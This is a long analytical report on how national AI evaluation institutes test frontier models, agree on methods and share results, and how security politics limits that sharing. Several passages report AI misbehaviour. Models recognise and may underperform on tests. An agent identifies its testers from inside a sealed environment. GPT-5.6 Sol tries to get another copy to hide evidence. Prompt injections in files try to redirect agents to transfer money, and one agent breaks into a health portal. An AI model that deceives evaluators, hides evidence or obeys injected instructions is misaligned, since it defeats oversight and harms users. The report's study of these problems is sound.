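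Governments have some thresholds too, but these don't give the institutes a common standard. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a threshold based on the size of the training run rather than test performance. The US framework for early access relies on a classified cyber benchmark, which most foreign institutes can't apply. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks. The Network's two main documents on evaluation, from February and July 2026, set no level of performance at which a member must act.

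The statistics would be manageable. Suppose the institutes required a model to have less than a 20% chance of completing a simulated cyberattack and, as with generic drugs, uncertainty counted against the developer. If the model failed all 10 attempts, the upper end of the 90% confidence interval would be about 26%, so it wouldn't pass. If it failed 14 out of 14, the upper end would be about 19%, so it would pass.

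The institutes would find it much harder to agree on what the 20% meant. Fourteen failures with a poor harness or a small budget are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could achieve, so the institutes would also need a standard for how hard a tester had tried. They would have to show that success in the simulation was related to success against real networks. Drug regulators could settle on 80–125% because doctors had long experience of how patients respond to different doses. Nobody has comparable experience of the harm that follows from a given score on a cyber test, and even with it, governments would disagree about how much risk to accept.

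A shared threshold could have a more modest purpose, such as triggering further tests. France's institute, INESIA, has moved in this direction with a paper on what evaluators should prioritise when money and time are short. According to AISI's summary, the paper advises evaluators to settle in advance what decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. If several institutes wrote down their answers before testing the same model, they would at least learn whether they agreed.

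### What happens when a model recognises a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested. A model might notice that a scenario is too neat, that the names are fictional, or that a folder contains files that seem planted to invite misbehaviour. If it then behaves better than usual, it will look safer than it is. It could also deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

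In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model had said it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit.

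The 13% counts only cases where the model said it suspected a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers are still working out how to measure this. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour. To show that, testers have to compare how the model behaves with and without clues that it is being tested, and removing some clues may leave others.

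A model with tools can investigate the environment in which it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI described placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation running it and one of the operators, and worked out when some of AISI's research had taken place.

Older regulators have also had to deal with products that can detect a test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test but turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

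Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after American regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. The EU later added road tests to its approval process.

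AI models aren't the only products that can recognise tests, but car regulators had several advantages in dealing with the problem. They could measure the same pollutants, nitrogen oxides, on the road and in the laboratory, so a road test could expose Volkswagen's software no matter how it recognised the official test. Volkswagen's engineers had written the code deliberately and could remove it, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and training it to stop mentioning them might only teach it not to say when it recognises one. American regulators could also keep Volkswagen's new cars off the market until the company explained itself, but UK AISI and CAISI have no such power over models.

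The closest AI equivalent of a road test is watching models in real use, and developers control nearly all of that information. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal use had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR added that it might worry more if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think testers can use an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation to distinguish a model that misbehaves less from one that hides it better, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

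### What the Network has agreed about testing

The Network's members agreed on a set of principles in San Diego and published them in February 2026. Under these principles, evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, state their uncertainty, check transcripts for faults, and consider whether a model behaves differently in other languages. They should also decide whether to measure the best a model can do or its performance in normal use, the choice that separated Astra's two scores.

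Most of this would be uncontroversial in any laboratory. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary". Members and companies hadn't settled whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to harm, or how flexible a common report template should be. According to AISI, they agreed that whole AI systems should be tested as well as models, but didn't yet know how best to do it. Singapore's institute has since published a paper on that question.

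The best practice document of July 2026 is much more practical. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests that the US centre released for comment early in the year, and gives independent evaluators more detailed advice on elicitation. The Network advises them to record the model version, the company serving the model, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on. It also advises them to run each question several times, since answers can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. If another AI model grades the answers, the Network recommends checking a sample of its grades against human ones.

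An evaluator that keeps adjusting its prompts until the score goes up may end up with prompts that suit only those particular questions. One of the Network's most useful rules is therefore to split the questions into three separate groups. As a rule of thumb, it recommends a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. The smaller final group makes the result less precise. On a 600-question test, the margin of error for a model that got half the questions right would be about 8 percentage points if the evaluator kept 150 questions for the end, compared with about 4 points if it used all 600.

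The document also covers the faults that troubled METR and OpenAI. It advises evaluators to look for questions that models may have seen in training, search transcripts for cheating, and report any remarks that suggest a model recognised the test. Institutes that followed this advice would find it much easier to explain why their results differed, but the results might still differ because each evaluator chooses its own benchmark, prompts and settings.

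The exclusions matter more for frontier models. The document covers existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities, in which software or another model grades the answers. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with, for example, an internet search, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. Much of its advice also applies to agents, but readers who want more on them need other guides, including NIST AI 800-2.

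METR's software tasks, ARC-AGI-3 and UK AISI's cyberattack simulations all test agents. Uplift studies come closest to measuring whether a model would help someone cause harm. The Network's most detailed guidance therefore covers the tests that are easiest to standardise and leaves out most of those that would matter in deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release. The Network had a sensible reason for this, since new evaluators will probably start with automated tests. Its members plan to work on agents next.

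The document is still a good start for a network that was less than two years old. The institutes have begun to agree on procedure and on how to report uncertainty. They share a vocabulary for describing what a test measures, but they haven't agreed on what to measure or on any thresholds. Developers have an interest in further agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected that the British and American institutes use different methods, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

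In October 2026 UK AISI said that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, especially as some risks now appear while a model is still in development. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI invites companies to help write new practices that could later inform formal technical standards. AISI says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers, so companies will be free to ignore these practices.

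## What happened when the institutes tested models together?

The Network's members tested models together before they wrote any guidance on testing. They published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 and learned a good deal about why competent teams get different scores from the same model. They ran the exercises to improve their methods, mostly on models that anyone could download, and did not judge whether any model was safe.

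In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined what each of the ten members did in these exercises. They found no later published exercise as of October 2026.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Test items | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Automatic, against known answers |
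| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia for one language each | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 699 English prompts and over 6,000 translations, in 10 languages | One AI judge, then people |
| Cyber, February 2025 | UK | Mistral Large | 40 tasks and 13,000 prompts, each tried 10 times | Members reviewed transcripts |
| Fraud and data leaks by agents, July 2025 | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations | Two, unnamed | About 1,500 tasks in 9 languages | Two AI judges, then people |
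| Cyberattacks by agents, July 2025 | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Two, unnamed | Two public benchmarks, 10 attempts per task | Task success and transcript review |

### Three institutes and one maths test

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. At least two of their three benchmarks were probably too easy for a model this good. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn about the process of joint testing.

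The clearest lesson came from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three teams showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. But the model got 96.4% of the problems right in the American test and 94.8% in the British one, while Singapore's first figure was 89.9%.

Chance can't explain a gap of that size. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, and the standard error of a score, which measures how much it is likely to vary by chance, is:

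standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of problems. The formula gives 0.5 percentage points for the American score, the same as the margin the American team reported, and 0.8 points for Singapore's first score. The two scores were 6.5 points apart, or about 86 problems.

The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to the limit on how much the model could write, which can cut it off before it reaches an answer. After they fixed these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The share of problems marked wrong fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about six in ten of the apparent mistakes came from the test setup.

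Singapore's corrected score doesn't independently confirm the American one, because the team already knew the other scores when it looked for the fault. Laboratories in a formal comparison normally don't know each other's scores. Still, Singapore might never have found the problem if it had tested the model alone, since 89.9% is a believable score.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for it. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The Americans asked the model to reason first, spent extra time tailoring detailed instructions, and got 82.7.

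Debugging would not remove this difference, because all three scores were correct for the prompts used. If a rule had required a score of 80, the same model would have passed the American test and failed the other two. To avoid this, the institutes would have had to agree beforehand on how much effort to put into elicitation.

Only the US ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team gave all its worked examples in English, which may have widened the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers and designed their next exercise around them.

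### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

Singapore and Japan led the multilingual exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

The organisers took 699 English prompts from three existing datasets, one of them Japanese. Some were requests for help with crimes, copyright violations or invasions of privacy. Another 251 were prompt injections, which are written to make a model ignore its instructions and, for example, reveal a password. The institutes translated the prompts into nine languages, by hand and by machine, and native speakers checked the results. Canada, for instance, used Microsoft's Bing Translator and had a native speaker correct the Cantonese. For some languages the institutes translated only part of the set.

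Singapore ran both models in all ten languages on its own testing platform, Moonshot. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Staff at the other institutes then labelled the answers in their languages, following a guide Singapore had written. Where a person and the AI judge disagreed, the person's label counted.

Some results depended heavily on language. The Japanese team tested 251 prompt injections and found that 63.7% succeeded against one model in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. Against the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. The Korean team looked at 127 cases in which an injection worked in either Korean or English but not both, and in 98 of them it worked in Korean. An institute that tested only in English would have badly underestimated this weakness, and few institutes could have produced these results without cooperating.

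The results also depended on the grader. In one part of the Japanese test, human graders rejected 81 of the first model's 400 answers as unacceptable. The AI judge rejected only 41, all of which the humans also rejected. For the second model, the humans rejected 30 answers and the judge rejected 11.

| 400 Japanese answers per model | Acceptable, according to the AI judge | Acceptable, according to people |
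|---|---|---|
| First model | 89.8% | 79.8% |
| Second model | 97.3% | 92.5% |

Under a rule that allowed up to 15% unacceptable answers, the first model would have passed with the AI judge and failed with human graders. The judge often accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even if harmful advice followed. In an example from the report, a user asked whether a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what kind of hair sample was needed. The judge accepted this answer, but the human grader did not.

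The true disagreement may have been larger, because the human graders could see the judge's verdict and which model had written each answer. Some may have gone along with the judge without thinking the case through. This could also help explain why they never overruled any of its rejections in this part of the test. The Japanese team recommended hiding both the verdict and the model's identity from graders in future.

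People also disagreed with each other. Korea's four reviewers differed on several answers, and one sometimes reached a different verdict on a second reading. French and English graders judged similar answers differently because they disagreed about how much detail would be useful to a wrongdoer. Canada found that one supposedly improper request concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Because countries' laws differ, two institutes could agree about what a model had said and still disagree about whether it was acceptable.

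Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but a slightly different computing environment. Comparing their scores with Singapore's could have shown how closely two institutes' results matched, but Vij and colleagues don't make that comparison.

The UK led a separate strand of cyber tests on Mistral Large. It ran 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean, and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, ten times each. Several other members then studied the transcripts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for this strand, but reports that agreeing on prompts and software in advance saved time and made the results easier to interpret.

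A common setup can hide faults, though. If all three teams in the pilot had used Singapore's original software settings, they would probably all have reported about 90% on the maths test and taken their agreement as a good sign. They found the fault only because they had set up their tests separately.

### Testing agents

The third exercise covered agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. The Network published a summary in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cyberattacks.

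*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of the fraud and leakage tasks. The organisers adapted 148 from public datasets, for example by turning a question about how to do something harmful into an instruction to do it. Kenya wrote another 10 on phishing, impersonation and other fraud. With eight translations of each task, the total is 1,422, close to the figure of about 1,500 in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

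The agents worked with simulated tools, so nobody would lose real money or data. In one kind of task, a user asks an agent to do something harmless, such as read a file. The file contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to somebody else. The agent passes if it ignores or refuses that instruction.

In English, the agents passed about 40% of the tasks. The best result in any language was about 57% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller one. In the earlier exercise on ordinary conversation, the best results for particular categories reached about 99%. UK AISI suggests that models may be less safe as agents, but notes that the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data.

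The scoring is another reason for caution, because an agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by not managing to use its tools. A low pass rate therefore combines dangerous behaviour with overcaution and incompetence, and a government would respond to these very differently. The members recognised this and recommended that human graders record more than a pass or a fail.

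This time two AI models served as judges, and the organisers measured how often each disagreed with people:

discrepancy rate = tasks on which judge and person disagree ÷ tasks that the person could grade

On average, one judge disagreed with people on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. A rate of 23% would mean disagreeing on roughly 36 of the 158 tasks in each language. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than people. According to Adan and Wiaterek's paper, the disagreement rates ranged from 15% to 41% and were highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories.

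In the cyber strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two openly available models on the same two benchmarks. They first used identical settings to check that their setups were consistent, then each changed different settings. This was the closest the later exercises came to institutes repeating each other's measurements, although UK AISI's summary doesn't compare the three sets of starting scores.

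One model became less accurate when the teams increased the randomness of its answers, while the other hardly changed. The models also ran into bugs in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low. Doubling the limit on their output from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. However, GPT-5.5 later did better once UK AISI lifted the 2.5-million-token limit, which is consistent with the exercise's more general advice to keep raising the limit until it stops making a difference.

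### Unreleased models

The Network's exercises involved many institutes, but the reports on them don't describe any of the models as unreleased, and the models in the first two exercises were already public. In late 2024 the American and British institutes came closer to what supporters of joint testing have in mind when they worked together to test two leading models before release, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1.

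In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) called the Anthropic test and the Network's pilot the first real signs of collaboration. Hersey also asked whether cooperation would suffer because the UK seemed less inclined to make developers submit their models and the US institute's future was in doubt.

No comparable joint report by the two institutes on an unreleased model has become public since. They may have continued to compare results in private, and both have kept testing new models separately.

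Developers don't always disclose who tested a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google gave outside organisations access to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off, in at least one case for more than three weeks, but did not name them. If two institutes had been among them, the public would not know whether their findings agreed.

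### Who did the work, and who used the results?

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models, and Singapore and the UK did both in all three exercises. Australia ran tests in the second and third, before it had an institute, and drew on outside researchers from universities, companies and the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU AI Office only commented on the second exercise but ran cyber tests in the third, so the one member with strong legal powers was gaining practical experience.

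Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any exercise. Kenya had no institute when the Network began. Adan and colleagues now describe one with a permanent evaluation team but no publicly documented computing resources of its own. Singapore ran the tasks Kenya had written and scored them with its own methods. Adan and colleagues argue that a country in this position takes part without gaining the ability to evaluate models for itself. Canada is rich and played a similar role, so money can't be the whole explanation. The public record doesn't show whether either country wanted to do more.

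This matters if institutes are to rely on each other's results, because a member of the Network that can't run a model has to take the result on trust. A medicines agency can still check a foreign inspection for itself.

The United States gradually dropped out of the exercises. It helped lead the pilot in November 2024, contributed only to the cyber analysis in February 2025, and is not listed among the nine participants in the agent exercise. President Trump had taken office in January 2025, but the exercise reports don't explain the absence. The US, where most leading developers are based, stayed in the Network but did not take part in the largest joint exercise to date.

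No government is known to have delayed a model or required changes to one because of a joint result. The exercises were not designed for that. The Network warned readers not to treat the February results as evidence about whether a model was fit for release. It also didn't reveal which results belonged to which model, so a regulator who read that 63.7% of the Japanese prompt injections had succeeded could not tell whether to contact Mistral or Google.

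Evaluators and developers have made more use of the work. The Network's best practice document of July 2026 reflects the exercises' lessons about repeated runs and AI judges. The same month, the Frontier Model Forum published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It cites Singapore's joint testing as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English.

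## How does national-security competition limit what institutes share?

Nearly all frontier developers are based in the United States or China, and China isn't in the Network. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had the top models on the main capability indexes, but Chinese developers were not far behind. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

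The Network's other nine members have little to match this. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but neither company's models lead the indexes. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. An institute outside the United States that wants to test an unreleased frontier model therefore usually needs an American company's consent, and in 2026 it became clear that the institute might also need the American government's consent.

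The founders of the older networks each supervised firms that the others worried about. Central bank governors set up the Basel Committee after a German bank, Herstatt, failed in June 1974 without paying banks in New York the dollars it owed them. By the time of the 1988 Accord, many of the world's largest banks were Japanese, and they competed hard in London and New York. British supervisors needed help from their Japanese counterparts to judge whether these banks were sound, and Japanese supervisors needed the same help with British banks. When ICH began its work on medicines, companies in Europe, Japan and the United States developed most new drugs, and each group wanted to sell in the other two markets.

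Regulators that need information from each other have a selfish reason to answer requests, because one that refuses can expect refusals in return. The SEC, for example, exchanged many requests with foreign authorities. The US government has less to lose by withholding an American model from foreign testers, because no other member of the institutes' network has a comparable model to withhold in return.

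### What the other members can offer

The UK's main contribution is expertise. Its institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use, as CEPA notes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety nonprofits in several countries have adopted its tools. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to the AFP story *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times. American developers benefit directly when British testers find a weakness in their safeguards before criminals do.

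The EU's large market and its law covering companies that sell there give the Commission leverage over developers that no other foreign member has. That leverage is weaker when a developer isn't selling a model in Europe. When Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to selected organisations, members of the European Parliament complained that the EU couldn't assess its own vulnerabilities. NL Times reported that the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak wanted direct access to such systems so that Europe could prepare its defences.

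Other members contribute language skills and staff. Without Japanese and Korean speakers, the Network's joint exercises would have missed how much better some attacks worked in those languages than in English. But a developer can hire translators and private testers instead. A foreign institute has much less bargaining power than the developer, because if it is refused access, it has no other way to examine an unreleased American model.

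### How an export order could reach foreign testers

In June 2026 the US government used export law to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter said Anthropic would need a licence before it gave either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere, and could face civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes the letter, a copy of which Bloomberg saw. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

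Anthropic couldn't reliably screen users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It called the technique narrow and said that other public models could find the same software flaws without it. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the warning had come from an Amazon researcher by way of Amazon's chief executive.

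*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a second explanation, a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company.

The order was short-lived. On 26 June Lutnick let trusted partners on a list and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

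The way the restriction was imposed matters more to foreign institutes than the 18 days it lasted. American export rules cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown explains that Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company that a particular item now needs a licence without first publishing a general rule. The letter treated remote access to a model as an export, even though the model's weights stay on servers in the United States. It also covered "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country.

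Suppose a British tester in London sends prompts to Mythos 5 over the internet. Under the letter's terms, Anthropic would be exporting the model to Britain and would need a licence. If the tester instead flew to San Francisco and used a computer in Anthropic's office, that would be a deemed export, and Anthropic would still need a licence. Because a deemed export depends on the tester's nationality, a secure testing room on American soil wouldn't remove the requirement. The passage Bloomberg quoted contains no exception for allied governments.

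Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had tested both models before their launch, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order could therefore have affected the institute's later work, such as checking whether a repair to Fable's safeguards held. One peer said Anthropic had released the model even though the institute had found ways around its safeguards, and asked for statutory powers to stop such launches. The minister confirmed the testing but made no commitment on powers. She said Britain was in touch with the US government about the order.

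It isn't clear that the Commerce Department had the authority to do this. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. One of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq says nobody had previously used those grounds for a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

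Hoefer worries that individual enforcement decisions can start to function as a rule before anyone has debated one. There were signs of this by July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two people told CNBC the administration now decided which organisations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called the companies' participation voluntary, but a developer that had watched the government shut down a rival's products in June had a strong reason to do as officials asked, even without a formal order.

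### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, with looser safeguards than its public models. UK AISI did not get access, but the Financial Times, as cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that comparable American organisations did. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

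Anthropic gave no specific reason for leaving the institute out. It said in its launch announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back but had no confirmation, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report.

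On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's summary of the Politico report. A senior administration official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners. The official explained the policy by saying "Because they're American companies", and said it applied to every new frontier model.

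The United States has a reasonable case for testing at home first. A model that can find unknown flaws in software will find some in the systems of American power companies and government departments, and officials may want time to fix them. Each additional tester also increases the risk of a leak. But Britain and other allies run much of the same software, and American models can harm them directly. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, CNA reported.

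The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had reversed its request that AI developers not share models. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that Britain would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach this point.

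Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported, though he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models.

The limits on access to Mythos 5.1 are much better established than the White House request. Anthropic's announcement shows that Mythos 5.1 was for American organisations, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that his institute did not have it. The evidence for the request comes from unnamed people. Politico cited someone familiar with the matter and the senior official, and a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. Narayan's public statement about working with Washington to retain access makes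 the account more credible. But nobody has publicly established that the request was the reason for Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, and the date of the request isn't public.

The restriction may therefore have lasted longer or shorter than the 17 days between the two press reports. The reports also don't show that British testers lost every kind of access during that time. De Zoete had told the committee that his institute could still test some of the world's most capable models early. The British test of GPT-6 Astra could also fit the official's claim that the policy covered every frontier model, if American testers had finished with that model first.

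Later evidence shows that the AI Security Institute regained deep access to at least one developer's models. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI said the British team had examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber. This supports Narayan's claim that access would continue, at least for OpenAI's models. It doesn't show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1, or how long American testers had GPT-6.2 Astra before the British team did.

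A bank's foreign branch has to obey the law of the country where it operates, so the bank's home supervisor can't normally order the bank to keep the branch's records from that country. UK AISI had no power over either company comparable to the host country's power over the branch, so it had to wait for ministers to persuade the US government.

### Why a test result can be sensitive

The December tests used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI had spent five months building. Unlike earlier simulations, it had no deliberate route for the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra found its own way in on all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded. Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168.

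A company's security staff would want to know these test results. So would a criminal, who would learn which model was worth stealing or tricking, roughly what an attack would cost, and that an older model wasn't good enough. The criminal would gain even more from the prompts, harness and attack routes the testers used.

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), Lara Thurnherr asks whether information useful to other institutes could help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security if it leaked, and whether it is a company's proprietary information. She uses the answers to sort the information into three groups, which she calls "No Brainers", the "Gray Area" and "High Trust" information.

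| What an institute might share | Thurnherr's provisional advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards, general testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute | Share with the Network by default | Little danger from a leak |
| Detailed test methods, results after a model's release, forecasts of future capabilities | Decide case by case | Methods can help attackers, and results can damage relations with developers |
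| Results before release, early access to models, weights, trade secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers | Don't share with the whole Network by default, but consider trusted allies | A leak could help rivals or thieves |

The same result moves from the third group to the second when the developer releases the model. Before release, competitors could learn from a leak what is coming and how well a new approach works. After release, outsiders can discover some of this for themselves. But foreign institutes could contribute most by joining tests before release, when the developer still has time to act on what they find.

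Sharing test methods poses a different problem, because an attacker could use the same prompts and tools that evaluators use for elicitation, possibly on later models too. If one institute found a general way around a model's safeguards and sent it to nine others, it would be relying on the security of ten organisations until the developer fixed the flaw.

Drug regulators also protect secrets, but these are mostly commercial, and a confidentiality commitment protects them reasonably well. News that a tablet factory failed an inspection has no military value. In AI, as Thurnherr points out, it is often hard to separate research that makes systems safer from research that makes them more capable, so an institute can't simply share the first and withhold the second.

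Secrecy can also harm the government that keeps the secret. Thurnherr notes that some duplication is useful in a young science, because several teams should check important results. A country with a worrying finding needs other countries to fix the same software. UK ministers have sometimes chosen to warn people publicly. In their April 2026 *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, they said that the institute had found the first Mythos model substantially better at cyber offence than earlier models. After the Zero Energy tests, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

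These warnings suggest a workable compromise for released models, in which governments publish the conclusions defenders need and share the methods only with people who have to check them. The case for secrecy should also weaken with time. If Chinese models with public weights match a closed American model's cyber ability within four to seven months, as the British tests found, hiding that ability protects little afterward. But hiding a technique that still works on newer models could protect much more.

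Thurnherr warned that her framework would need frequent revision, partly because the UK and US institutes might lose their information advantage. She classed both as institutes with frontier companies in their jurisdictions. The autumn dispute showed how different their positions were, because the UK institute's advantage depended on companies that Washington could influence.

### The turn towards security

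Both institutes now describe their work largely in terms of national security. When the UK renamed its institute in February 2025, ministers said it would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. They also wanted it to examine models regardless of origin, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025).

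The American change went further in setting country against country. When Lutnick renamed the US institute CAISI in June 2025, he told it to assess American and adversaries' AI systems and to represent American interests against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. The second task is awkward because CAISI shares a network with several of the governments doing the regulating. The Network dropped "Safety" from its name six months later, though its new name refers to measurement rather than security.

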